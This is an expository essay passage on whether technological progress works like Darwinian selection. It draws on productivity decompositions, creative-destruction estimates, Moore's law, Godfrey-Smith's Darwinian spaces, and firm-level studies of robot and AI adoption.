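For the plants that stayed open, the second part is Price's selection term, and the first and third are together his improvement term. Selection among survivors was therefore slightly negative. Plants that were more productive in 1977 lost a little share on average, while plants that improved during the decade gained share. One could argue that the market was rewarding improvement, so part of the cross term should count as selection. Another method, which splits this term evenly, gives 65 percent to improvement within plants, 10 percent to shifts between them and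 25 percent to new plants replacing old ones. It is also less sensitive to errors in the records, since overstating a plant's output makes the plant look both larger and more productive.

New plants contribute about a quarter on either method. But even this is not all selection, because new plants tend to improve after they open, and a comparison ten years apart counts that improvement as part of the effect of their entry.

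Output per hour in the steel industry rose by about 30 percent. New mini-mills took business from the big integrated works, yet by the first method, 93 percent of the gain came from improvement within continuing plants. The surviving works had retooled and cut staff. The average steelworker's plant employed 7,000 people in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Improvement can therefore be hard on workers even when it displaces few firms.

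Retail is the main counter-example. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all the growth in American retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. It is probably easier to retool a steelworks than to turn a corner shop into a supermarket. Here too, the result depends on whether we count stores or firms, because a better new store may belong to an existing chain.

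*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) measured selection among 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, shifts of activity between firms accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. These figures exclude firms' entry and exit, which the data did not identify reliably.

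Dosi and his co-authors also tested the replicator equation more directly, by measuring how well a firm's productivity predicts its sales growth. Productivity accounted for between a sixth and a fifth of the variation in growth, and nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity. A firm's existing productivity lead over its industry had almost no predictive power, although growth should depend on that lead under the replicator equation. One explanation they offer is that official industry categories are too broad. Fiat, Audi and Ferrari all make cars, but a more productive Fiat plant takes few customers from Ferrari. Selection could be strong among firms that compete for the same customers and still look weak across the whole industry.

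Productivity helps firms survive. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri's *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (2017) found that more productive new American firms were less likely to close, though relative productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in closures. The strength of this selection also varies over time. According to *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025), Spanish firms that opened in 2002–2006 were about as productive as those that closed, and new firms were clearly more productive only in recessions. Even then, the gain in average productivity may not make people better off, because a recession can also leave fewer firms and less variety.

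*Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) uses firm-level accounts to attribute a slowdown in measured productivity growth entirely to the movement of business between firms. Selection can evidently contribute little to progress in ordinary times and still do harm when business shifts to the wrong firms.

### Inferring innovation from job gains and losses

Plant records show which factories grew, but not whether a new product replaced a rival's product or improved on one the same firm already sold, which is called own-product improvement. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) tried to distinguish the two using employment records for private nonfarm firms in the United States from 1983 to 2013. They had no product data, so they inferred the kind of innovation from the sizes of job gains and losses.

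In their model, a firm employs more people when it has more products or better ones. Through creative destruction, a firm captures a rival's product and grows a lot, while the rival shrinks a lot or closes. In a simple simulated economy with only creative destruction, most growing firms doubled their number of products and most shrinking firms lost half. A firm that improves its own product hires a few more people, while firms that fail to improve lose some as wages rise. In a simulated economy where firms only improved their own products, no firm closed and none shrank by more than about a quarter. NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017) compares a retailer that upgrades a shop with one that opens a new shop and drives out a competitor.

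The actual economy was somewhere in between. Firms that less than tripled in size over five years supplied about a third of all new jobs, which is more than creative destruction alone would produce. Closure rates are also evidence against pure creative destruction. If a firm closes only when rivals capture all its products, a firm with sixteen products should almost never close. Large American firms were on average about sixteen times the size of small ones, yet about 6 percent of them closed each year, compared with 8 percent of the small ones.

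Garcia-Macia and his co-authors then searched for the rates of innovation that best reproduced these patterns. For 1983–1993, they estimated that over five years a product had a 69 percent chance of being improved by its owner, a 9 percent chance of losing its market to another established firm and a 22 percent chance of losing it to a new one. They assumed that the average improvement was the same in each case, at 7.5 percent, so each source's contribution to growth depends largely on how often it occurs. Creative destruction supplied about 28 percent of productivity growth in the first two decades and 23 percent in the third. The share from firms improving their own products rose from 59 to 73 percent, and entirely new products supplied the rest.

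The inference assumes that changes in employment within an industry reflect innovation. But a firm might shrink because its owner died, in which case the method overstates creative destruction. A firm might also innovate by automating and so need fewer people. The assumption of equal improvements is also questionable, because a rival may need a bigger advance to capture a market than the firm that already holds it needs to keep it. That would make the estimate for creative destruction too low. The fitted model also produces too few small job gains, which suggests that the estimate is too high.

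Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, dropped the assumption of equal improvements and treated each plant as a product, so they could observe products appearing and disappearing. They attributed only 13 percent of growth between 1982 and 2013 to creative destruction. Firms up to five years old supplied nearly half of growth with less than a fifth of employment, but the newest contributed mostly by adding products, and those aged one to five by improving their own. Klenow and Li also separated plants that lost their market to a better version from plants that fell too far behind to stay open. Plants that fell too far behind made up 9 or 10 percent of plants in a typical year but held only 3 or 4 percent of jobs, so removing them does little to raise average productivity.

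The estimates move a good deal with the assumptions, as this comparison shows (in percent of productivity growth):

| Estimate | Creative destruction | New products | Own-product improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, 2003–2013 | 23 | 5 | 73 |
| The same, using job changes over one year instead of five | 11 | 6 | 83 |
| The same, with job changes imputed from productivity | 49 | 10 | 41 |
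| Klenow and Li, 1982–2013 | 13 | 27 | 60 |
| The same, counting all firms up to five years old as new | 17 | 40 | 43 |

The 49 percent figure deserves attention because hiring is slow and firms that become much more productive may take years to grow accordingly. But the figure relies on adjustments based on manufacturing data, and manufacturing is a small part of the economy.

Official statistics may also hide some creative destruction. When a product disappears, statisticians usually estimate its price change from the products that survive, so they miss the gain to buyers when something better replaces it. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, estimated that this hides at least 0.6 percentage points of American growth a year, mostly from creative destruction. Garcia-Macia and his co-authors attributed 0.30 of the 1.32 points of annual growth in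 2003–2013 to creative destruction. Adding all of the missing 0.6 points to both figures would raise the share from 23 percent to 47 percent (0.90 of 1.92 points). This adjustment is crude, since a proper one would re-estimate the whole model, but it shows that the share is still very uncertain.

Newer data on products point the same way. *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2025) found that French manufacturers often add several products in quick succession, and that 5 percent of firms create more than 76 percent of new products. Standard models of creative destruction have difficulty explaining such bursts, so the paper proposes a new one, in which creative destruction plays a substantially larger role in growth. A quarter is still a reasonable central estimate of the share of US progress that comes from firms displacing others, and anything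 from a tenth to a half is defensible.

### The threat of being displaced

Suppose a firm improves a product because a rival is about to replace it. The gain would count as own-product improvement in all of these accounts, although the firm would not have made the improvement without the rival. This is the most serious objection to reading the figures as evidence against competition, and Aghion developed it with several co-authors from 2001 onwards.

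Their argument depends on how much a firm gains by moving ahead. Suppose a firm with a technological lead earns 10 and a firm that lags behind earns nothing. If two equally advanced firms compete gently, each might earn 4, so taking the lead is worth another 6. If they compete fiercely and earn only 1 each, taking the lead is worth 9. Fierce competition therefore gives evenly matched firms more reason to innovate. But it gives a lagging firm less reason to innovate, because catching up is worth only 1 instead of 4.

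In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and others found that patenting in British industries rose with competition up to a point and then fell. A later study by Aghion and another group found that the arrival of foreign firms in Britain spurred innovation among established firms in industries close to the technological frontier, but not in industries far behind it.

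Evidence on whether competition from Chinese imports increases innovation is mixed. Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that European firms more exposed to these imports patented more and adopted more information technology. David Autor and co-authors found that American manufacturers facing the same competition patented less. Jo and Kim (2026) suggest that competition may instead change the kind of innovation. In their model, competitive pressure leads technologically advanced firms to defend their own products more intensively, which leaves rivals less room for creative destruction and slows growth. Regressions on American firm data support the model.

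The objection seems right for firms that are close rivals, and it preserves part of the third link, because competition can keep technology improving even if few firms go under. But the improvement then comes from managers who foresee a threat and respond to it, rather than from the elimination of weaker firms. Alchian's travellers needed no such foresight. This mechanism also does not guarantee that more competition always brings more progress.

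### Moore's law

Computer chips ought to be a favourable case for the third link, since they have improved enormously and older ones lose their value quickly. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that for decades. Selection among the chips of 1971, the best of which had a few thousand transistors, could not have produced one with billions.

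The doubling came mainly from making transistors smaller. Each new manufacturing process shrank their length and width to about 0.7 of the previous size, so about twice as many fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that smaller transistors could also run at lower voltages, so chips could hold more of them without running hotter. This held until the mid-2000s, so for thirty years engineers knew that they should make transistors smaller, and the difficulty was working out how.

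Getting there took coordination, because a chipmaker cannot print finer patterns until other companies can supply the light sources, lenses and light-sensitive coatings. None of those companies wants to be years early or late. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade and ran until 2016. It set out what each part of the process would have to achieve over roughly the next fifteen years and marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Competing firms used it to plan their research.

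They also had to spend more and more. Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of nearly 7 percent a year. Klenow and Li point out that their own growth accounting is compatible with this, because it measures where innovation occurs, not what sustains it.

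Many companies also left parts of the chip industry. Japanese competition drove Intel out of memory chips in 1985, and the number of companies making the most advanced logic chips fell from more than twenty around 2000 to three about two decades later. Many dropped out because they could not afford the next generation of factories. In these cases, the improvement came first and caused the displacement. The same is true of old chips in use. If every owner had kept them running, the newest chip would have been just as fast when it went on sale. But sales of replacement machines helped pay for research on the next generation, so retiring old machines did contribute somewhat to progress.

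The nearest measurement is for the whole American information and communication technology sector, where Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated that creative destruction supplied 17 percent of productivity growth in 1983–1993, 36 percent in 1993–2003 and 15 percent in the following decade. Productivity grew 26 percent a year in the middle decade, compared with 12 percent before and 10 percent after. By these figures, creative destruction accounts for about half of the acceleration. The researchers warn that their method is rather poorly suited to a sector whose growth changes pace so abruptly. Even so, firms' improvements to their own products contributed more to growth than creative destruction did in all three decades.

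The threat of displacement may still have driven progress under the roadmap. Moore called his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, and explained that every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Firms could see from the roadmap how fast their rivals expected to move, which made the threat clearer. A good deal of selection also took place before there was anything to sell. In the late 1990s the industry compared several possible successors to its existing method of printing chips, including X-rays, electron beams and extreme ultraviolet light. Engineers and their employers judged these largely on forecasts, and extreme ultraviolet reached large-scale production only some twenty years later.

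## How closely does technological change resemble biological evolution?

Lewontin's three conditions are easy to meet. Bacteria in a flask, pedigree dogs and pocket calculators all meet them, but that is not a good reason to expect the same results from all three. Butler inferred from the resemblance between machines and animals that machines would come to rule over people, so the strength of his inference depends on how far that resemblance goes.

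### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, proposed a way to treat the resemblance as a matter of degree. He scores a population on several scales, and the scores together give it a position in an abstract "Darwinian space". One region holds the paradigm cases, which are populations that can evolve new and useful structures. Elsewhere are marginal cases, in which something like natural selection goes on but achieves little. Cailin O'Connor (2012), reviewing the book in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the main scales:

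- Fidelity of inheritance (H): how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation (V): how much the individuals differ.
- Competition (α): how far one individual's reproductive success affects another's.
- Continuity (C): whether small changes in a trait bring only small changes in fitness.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S): how far success comes from an individual's own features, such as the length of its limbs, and how far from accidents such as lightning.

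A low score on a single scale can make a population marginal. Suppose a useful variant leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals, but only 40 percent of those offspring inherit the trait. The number of carriers then shrinks by a fifth each generation (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), and the trait disappears despite its advantage. For it to spread, more than half of the offspring would have to inherit it.

Technologies subject to lock-in score lower than one might expect on S, which measures how much a technology's success depends on its own features, because the order in which the first buyers happen to arrive can decide which technology wins.

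A population's position in the space can also change. The cells of an animal's body descend from free-living cells that competed with one another, but a liver cell's prospects now depend mostly on the animal it belongs to. Godfrey-Smith calls this change "de-Darwinization".

The scales are hard to measure, and Godfrey-Smith is content with scores of high, intermediate and low. O'Connor doubts that even this always works. Small changes might have moderate effects in every case in one population, while in another they might have no effect in half of the cases and drastic effects in the rest. The two populations could get the same average score for continuity, yet they would evolve quite differently. This seems a fair criticism of the scales as measures, but they are still useful for finding where two processes differ.

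### Placing the pocket calculator

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, applies the idea to technology, and to AI systems in particular. It gives most weight to three questions missing from the list above: whether someone designs the variants, whether lineages mix, and who decides what gets to reproduce. Adding these gives the following rough placements.

| Scale | Bacteria in broth | Pedigree dogs | Pocket calculators |
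|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High | High | Very high within a model; up to the engineers between models |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Mostly small | Small or large |
| Source of variation | Chance mutation | Chance mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Engineers' designs |
| Tangling of lineages | Some, because bacteria pass genes to one another | Some, because breeders can cross breeds | Heavy, because firms buy the same parts and copy each other |
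| Control over reproduction | Nobody | Breeders | Manufacturers |

A paradigm case of evolution needs copying that is very accurate but slightly imperfect. In plants and animals, DNA copying goes wrong at most about once in ten billion letters per generation, and those errors supply new variants. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they multiply without any source of variation. A calculator factory has the same limitation, since it turns out thousands of nearly identical units but no new designs. Organisms produce variants in the act of copying, whereas a manufacturer makes copies in the factory and variants in the design office, and could close either one and keep the other going.

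The size of steps matters because selection has trouble reaching a better design when the intermediate designs are worse. Suppose a design has a fitness of 1, and changing only its keyboard or only its circuit lowers this to 0.8, but changing both raises it to 1.5. If variants arise by one change at a time, a half-changed design that starts with 10 percent of the population will have about 1 percent after ten generations, leaving few copies in which the other change could occur. An engineer who expects the combination to work can make both changes at once. Busicom moved from mechanical calculators to electronic ones without building a series of machines that were each slightly more electronic than the last.

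### Variation on purpose

The engineer in that example produces directed variation, meaning new variants made on purpose and with some idea of how they will perform. Directed variation is probably the most important difference between technological change and natural selection, and it is directly relevant to the claim that technology progresses because weaker designs are eliminated.

If one random change in a thousand improves a design, testing will reject 999 changes on average before finding a good one, so testing explains nearly all of the improvement. If half of an engineer's proposals succeed, testing will reject only one on average, and most of the improvement comes from what the engineer already knew. Selection occurs in both cases, and buyers may be equally demanding, but selection explains much less of the result in the second.

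Engineers' knowledge also came partly from trial and error. Boudry and Friederich describe aircraft design as partly trial and error and partly the application of known physical laws, and the tests that established those laws had failures of their own. On this view, directed variation moves much of the selection from the market to the laboratory. But a failed experiment is very different from a failed firm or a scrapped machine, so selection in the laboratory does not show that progress depends on driving out working technologies.

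People can direct variation and selection separately. Plant breeders sometimes bombard seeds with radiation to produce random mutations, then select the plants they like. Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more than the source of variation, because breeders who control selection will get the traits they want even from random mutations. Markets are harder to classify because each buyer chooses a calculator with some foresight, but nobody decides which calculators will still exist in ten years.

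Thomas Reydon, a philosopher of biology, argues in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking* (2025) that evolutionary explanations outside biology are meant to account for the aspects of a thing's form that human design cannot completely explain. By this standard, evolutionary theory has little to add about why a chip's transistors are small, since engineers set out to shrink them and can describe how they did it. It has more to add about why offices settled on a keyboard layout that a typist designing for speed would not have chosen.

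The balance can shift as people learn more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Boudry and Friederich draw on, extended the idea of de-Darwinization to culture, arguing that people have increasingly taken deliberate control of traditions and tools that once changed without much reflection. If Dennett is right, machines have become less like animals since 1863, the opposite of the trend Butler described.

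### Lineages that join

Species inherit traits mostly from their ancestors, while firms also copy their contemporaries, a form of horizontal transmission. George Basalla and W. Brian Arthur point out that inventors can also combine parts and ideas from several unrelated devices in a new one.

Copying between firms counts as selection if one tracks methods rather than firms. Take again the two firms of equal size that produce 100 and 120 units per worker. If the first copies the second's method, average output per worker rises from 110 to 120. Neither firm has gained or lost any business, so selection among firms contributed nothing. The whole rise comes from selection among methods, as the better one spread from half the industry to all of it. The success of a better technology therefore doesn't show that the firms using the worse one went under. Unlike an animal, which cannot acquire its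 competitor's better teeth, a firm can buy the machine its competitor uses, and a clerk can learn to use a calculator.

It also matters how firms choose what to copy. In *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, Abrantes describes three rules that Godfrey-Smith compared. An agent can imitate whichever neighbour is doing best, copy whatever most neighbours do, or work out what would have been the best response to the neighbours' behaviour. Godfrey-Smith argues that imitating the best neighbour can sustain Darwinian evolution in a population of behaviours, but that copying the majority cannot. This makes sense, because copying the majority spreads whatever is already common, regardless of how well it performs. Typists who learn QWERTY because offices use it come close to following the majority rule. A firm that calculates its best response may adopt a method that none of its neighbours uses,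 so its behaviour need not be inherited from anyone.

Joined lineages also make the history of a technology hard to reconstruct. Suppose an early calculator has neither a memory key nor a printer. One later model has the memory key, another has the printer and a third has both. A branching tree can explain all four only if someone invented a feature twice or dropped one. Otherwise, the maker of the third model borrowed from two lines. Anyone who draws family trees of artefacts, as Ilya Tëmkin and the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge did for cornets, faces this problem. Historians of musical instruments can't assume that borrowing is rare, as biologists often can.

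Erik Gjesfjeld and co-authors avoided the need for a tree by studying when American car models appeared and disappeared, much as palaeontologists study the first and last dates of fossil species. Such dates can show whether new models become rarer, or old ones disappear faster, as a market fills up. They are less informative about causes. Casio dropped its six-digit calculator while its market share was growing, and Bowmar's calculators disappeared because Bowmar went bankrupt, but both would look like extinctions in a table of dates.

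Biological lineages also tangle, to varying degrees. Boudry and Friederich note that bacteria and similar single-celled organisms commonly acquire genes from neighbours, and that this sometimes happens in plants and animals, even across species. If such horizontal transmission were enough to show that technology does not evolve, the same would be true of much of life on Earth.

### Firms that plan

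The economist Edith Penrose made the best-known case against borrowing from biology in a 1952 article, *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. She criticized two analogies by Kenneth Boulding and Alchian's account of markets as selectors. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Penrose accepted analogies that merely enliven a dull passage. But she held that an analogy meant to explain something requires reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common for the explanation of one to explain the other, at least in part. She thought firms did not meet this condition because the people who run them have purposes, above all the pursuit of profit, and a theory that ignores purposes leaves out the main cause.

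Alchian could answer that he never denied that people have purposes, and claimed only that an observer can predict which firms survive without knowing those purposes. That answer is reasonable where managers are as ignorant as his travellers leaving Chicago, but it works less well where they can foresee changes. A chipmaker with a roadmap could prepare for its rivals' next products, whereas a bacterium cannot prepare for an antibiotic it has never been exposed to.

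Penrose also worried that such analogies give the growth of firms an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability, and so divert attention from human decisions, ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the early buds around it, and called this "the working out of a law of nature and a law of God". The comparison suits his purpose poorly, since a gardener decides which buds to cut. Levallois connects Penrose's concern with her own politics and with the reputation of social Darwinism in post-war America, and finds that later commentators have consistently ignored this part of her article.

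This second complaint undermines the last step in the argument about machines, that human abilities *will* be retired. Even if selection among firms were strong, it would depend partly on taxes, patents and safety rules, which people can change. The complaint does not undermine the more modest claim that, under given rules, firms with poor methods tend to do badly. Late in life, Penrose praised the growth of evolutionary economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion of it and no longer took human deliberation for granted.

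### The dispute over generalized Darwinism

Hodgson is one of the main defenders of the view that Penrose rejected. In *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen (2006) argue that variation, selection and inheritance are needed to explain the evolution of any complex system of varied, replicating entities, in nature or in society. In their view, these principles apply even though people act intentionally, and would still apply if people passed on what they had learned, as the pre-Darwinian naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed animals passed on traits acquired during life. But they also hold that Darwinian principles are never sufficient for such explanations.

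Ulrich Witt, another evolutionary economist, disagrees. In *Generic Features of Evolution and Its Continuity*, he calls it problematic to borrow the concepts of neo-Darwinian biology for other fields. He has also argued that the spread of novelty drives cultural change and that selection matters less. Aldrich, Hodgson, Hull and colleagues used Price's formula to reply to him in *In defence of generalized Darwinism* (2008). They read Witt as claiming only that the formula's improvement term is larger than its selection term. They say he could be right about that without contradicting any Darwinian principle, and that something would still have to remove the useless novelties.

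By the same reasoning, the evidence that most American productivity growth comes from firms improving their own products doesn't count against generalized Darwinism. The difficulty is that the opposite evidence wouldn't have counted against it either. *Can Darwinism be “Generalized” and of what use would this be?* (Levit, Hossfeld and Witt, 2011) argues that the abstract principles don't explain any actual process. Explaining one requires specific hypotheses, which don't follow from the principles and aren't easier to find with their help.

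Levit, Hossfeld and Witt support this with the history of biology, where the three principles did not separate Darwin's followers from their rivals. Supporters of orthogenesis, for example, often accepted natural selection but held that the variation within each line of descent was strongly constrained and ran in only one of many possible directions. Biologists eventually rejected orthogenesis, but it describes computer chips during the decades of Moore's law fairly well, because the whole industry varied its designs toward smaller transistors. An economist who knew only that chips vary, sell unequally and resemble their predecessors could not have said whether they would evolve as Darwin described or as the supporters of orthogenesis did.

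Others have reached similar conclusions. Reydon observes that researchers outside biology mostly use a "flattened" picture of evolution that lacks the detail of the original. According to Levallois, Richard Nelson, who helped found evolutionary economics, preferred to start with what firms actually do and build a theory around it. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three nested kinds of model, the evolutionary, the selectional and the replicative. They credit selectional models with much of the progress in the study of culture, but think that achieving it meant ignoring how people reconstruct what they learn when they pass it on. An engineer who takes apart a rival's calculator and builds a cheaper one is doing a similar kind of reconstruction.

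*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include cultural change, so the question is how useful it is to do so. Hodgson and Knudsen seem to be right that the description fits technology. But Levit, Hossfeld and Witt's point is more relevant to predicting what will happen to people whose tasks machines take over, because we can't infer anything about wages or jobs from that fit.

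### Machines that do not reproduce

Perhaps the most obvious objection to the comparison is that machines have no offspring. Godfrey-Smith writes that "Reproduction is at the center of Darwinism", since we can't talk about heritability or fitness without knowing which individual is the parent of which. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* also treats reproduction as the key question, asking whether social entities reproduce autonomously and so form populations that selection can act on.

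Butler argued in *Erewhon* that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need human help, just as red clover has one even though it needs the bumblebee to pollinate it. But a manufacturer, unlike a bee, deliberately chooses which calculator to make more of and can stop at any time. Whoever controls the copying determines which traits count as fit, as Butler himself pointed out when he wrote of "subservience to the use of man". The lack of independent reproduction therefore undermines his conclusion that selection would produce machines that serve themselves, at least for as long as people keep control of the copying.

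Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) go further and argue, in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, that selection does not require parents. They replace heredity with what they call memory, meaning that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time, for whatever reason. One source of this stability is that offspring resemble their parents. Another is niche construction, in which individuals change their surroundings in lasting ways, as beavers do by building dams.

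To show that this could work, they wrote a simulation with two types of unit, A and B. Neither can reproduce, and the environment produces both at random. But a unit can alter the environment to make it more likely to produce units of the same type. At regular intervals the program destroys every unit, leaving only the altered environment. In one set of runs, B started with twice A's rate of production, but only A could alter the environment. With unlimited resources, A made up 83 percent of the population after two of these extinctions.

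Greater durability did not make up for being unable to alter the environment. When B lasted twice as long as A but could not alter the environment, A quickly took over. When both could alter it and A did so twice as effectively, they ended up in similar numbers. The last runs used a grid of 100 environments, only one of which produced A at the start. At each extinction, every unit had a 1 percent chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of being destroyed. B again lasted twice as long and could not alter its environment. A was more common across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced B after 35.

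Papale and colleagues are mainly interested in the origin of life, where selection would have had to begin before anything could reproduce. They suggest that corporations and social institutions might also evolve without reproducing. This idea seems to fit machines at least as well. Cars on the road bring petrol stations, mechanics and better roads, which give factories a reason to build more cars. A QWERTY typewriter likewise leaves behind a trained typist. If the argument is right, we can say that such machines are under selection without treating one machine as the parent of another. We would also judge a machine's fitness partly by how it affects demand for its own kind, which may matter more than how long it runs.

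This would change less than it might seem, because the simulation is a proof of concept with two fixed types and no new variants. It shows how one existing type can spread at the expense of another, much as Arthur's model of lock-in does. Papale and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how new traits arise would require a population that keeps regenerating in a way that lets small variations accumulate. Machines still depend on engineers for this.

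## Do firms that automate drive out firms that do not?

Firms buy most machines, so competition among firms could help spread automation. If firms that automate take business from those that don't, automation will spread even where managers and workers would rather keep the old methods. *Adopt or Be Undercut (2026)* makes a strong version of this claim about AI. It argues that once a company's peers cut costs with AI, the company's directors have a duty to do the same, and that companies that still refuse eventually disappear.

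To show that firms that automate drive out firms that do not, a study would have to find that the first group gains market share after automating, that the second shrinks or closes, and that automation is the cause. Causation is the hardest part to show because well-run firms tend both to grow and to buy new machines, so they might have outgrown their rivals even without automating.

### Robots in French and Spanish factories

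*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers that were in business throughout 2010–2015. The 598 that bought industrial robots in those years were mostly large firms and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. After adjustments for industry, location, and initial size and productivity, the robot buyers' hours of work grew by 10.9 percent relative to other firms. Their value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought in, grew by about 20 percent, and the share of value added that went to workers fell by 4.3 percentage points.

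Some of an adopter's growth may come at the expense of its rivals, so robots can reduce employment in an industry even when the firms that buy them hire more workers. Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people who each make 10 units a month, so the industry makes 10,000 units. Two of the firms buy robots, cut their prices and expand to 1,500 units each, with 110 workers each. The lower prices raise the industry's total sales slightly, to 10,200 units. That leaves 7,200 units for the other eight firms, or 900 each, which takes 90 workers per firm. Each adopter has hired ten people, but employment in the industry has fallen from 1,000 to 940. It would have held steady only if total sales had risen to 10,800 units.

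A simple comparison of the firms in this example can also mislead. Adopters now employ 20 more people than the other firms do, but they hired only 10. The rest of the difference is due to the other firms shrinking.

Acemoglu and his co-authors looked for such losses by measuring how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. This overlap can differ between two firms in the same main industry, because one may also sell in a second industry where robots are more common. With firms weighted by size, a 10-percentage-point rise in adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in a firm's employment and a 2.1 percent fall in its value added, though the value-added estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. For the industry as a whole, a 20-point rise in adoption, the average in the sample, was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment. Adopters'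 gains added 0.7 percent, and their rivals' losses subtracted 3.9 percent.

The sample contains only firms that survived to 2015, so it can't show whether robots drove any firm out of business. The firms that bought robots may also have been about to outgrow their rivals for other reasons, such as a popular new product. In the published version, Acemoglu and colleagues call the employment result a negative association.

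In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) went further in separating the effect of robots from existing differences between firms. They used a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016, which asked about robots every four years. Firms that later bought robots were already larger and more productive, so they gave more weight to adopters that looked unlikely to adopt and to non-adopters that looked likely to. This made the two groups similar in sales, recent growth, productivity and other traits. In this comparison, robots raised a firm's output by almost 25 percent within about four years and its employment by around 10 percent.

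The researchers also checked whether firms that would have robots four years later were already producing more. The estimated difference was 5 to 7 percent, though it was not statistically significant, so some of the measured benefit of robots may come from better firms adopting them first.

Spanish firms without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs, and somewhat more of their output, when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to half. When Koch and colleagues instead measured the spread of robots by the number installed in the industry, the estimated losses were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although robot users still did better than other firms. The evidence on closures is weaker still. In their introduction, Koch and colleagues describe exit rates among non-adopters as significantly higher, but they call this "some weak evidence" when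 they present the results. The adopters' lead in productivity also did not widen steadily, since non-adopters did markedly better on that measure between 2007 and 2014.

American evidence is broadly similar. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, compared manufacturing plants in the same industries and labour markets between 2010 and 2022. Employment in plants that adopted robots rose by 15 percent relative to plants that did not, and the non-adopters lost jobs. Robots therefore probably help a firm take business from its rivals, but these studies provide much weaker evidence that the rivals close.

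### Firms that use AI

The clearest case of AI users driving out non-users is a large online marketplace for stock images. The platform began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022 but still banned them for subjects that involved brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared the markets that allowed AI images with similar markets that did not. Where the platform allowed AI images, the number of active sellers rose by 88 percent, while the number who did not use AI fell by about 23 percent. Total sales rose by 39 percent, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially.

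This is better evidence of cause than the robot studies, because the platform allowed AI in some markets and not others. Sellers who used AI did not undercut anyone, since the platform charges the same price for every image. They won customers with a larger and more varied supply, and new images also became slightly better by the researchers' measure. The "firms" that left were artists, who can stop uploading far more easily than a manufacturer can close a factory, and some may have continued to work elsewhere.

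The effect also depended on the kind of picture. Artists who didn't use AI left in larger numbers where the images did not show people. Images of people require a legal release from the person depicted, which is harder to get for an AI-generated likeness. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime-style art, posted less after a prominent image generator launched, even though most of them did not adopt it as a main tool. Their illustrations also received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, probably because successive pictures in a comic have to match closely in style.

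Established companies show much smaller differences. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys and accounts of more than 12,000 firms, mostly European, from 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI or big data analytics had about 16 percent higher sales per worker than other firms in the same country, sector, year, size group and age group. The gap fell to 3 percent once the analysis also controlled for profitability, debt, investment and total assets, so most of it reflected other differences between firms that used these technologies and firms that did not.

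To better isolate the effect of AI, Aldasoro and his co-authors matched each European firm with five similar American firms and used their AI adoption in place of its own. They estimated that adopting AI raised productivity by 4 percent, with no clear change in employment. But they chose the matches partly on innovation and management practices, which the final comparison does not otherwise account for, so the 4 percent may still include some benefit from being innovative or well managed.

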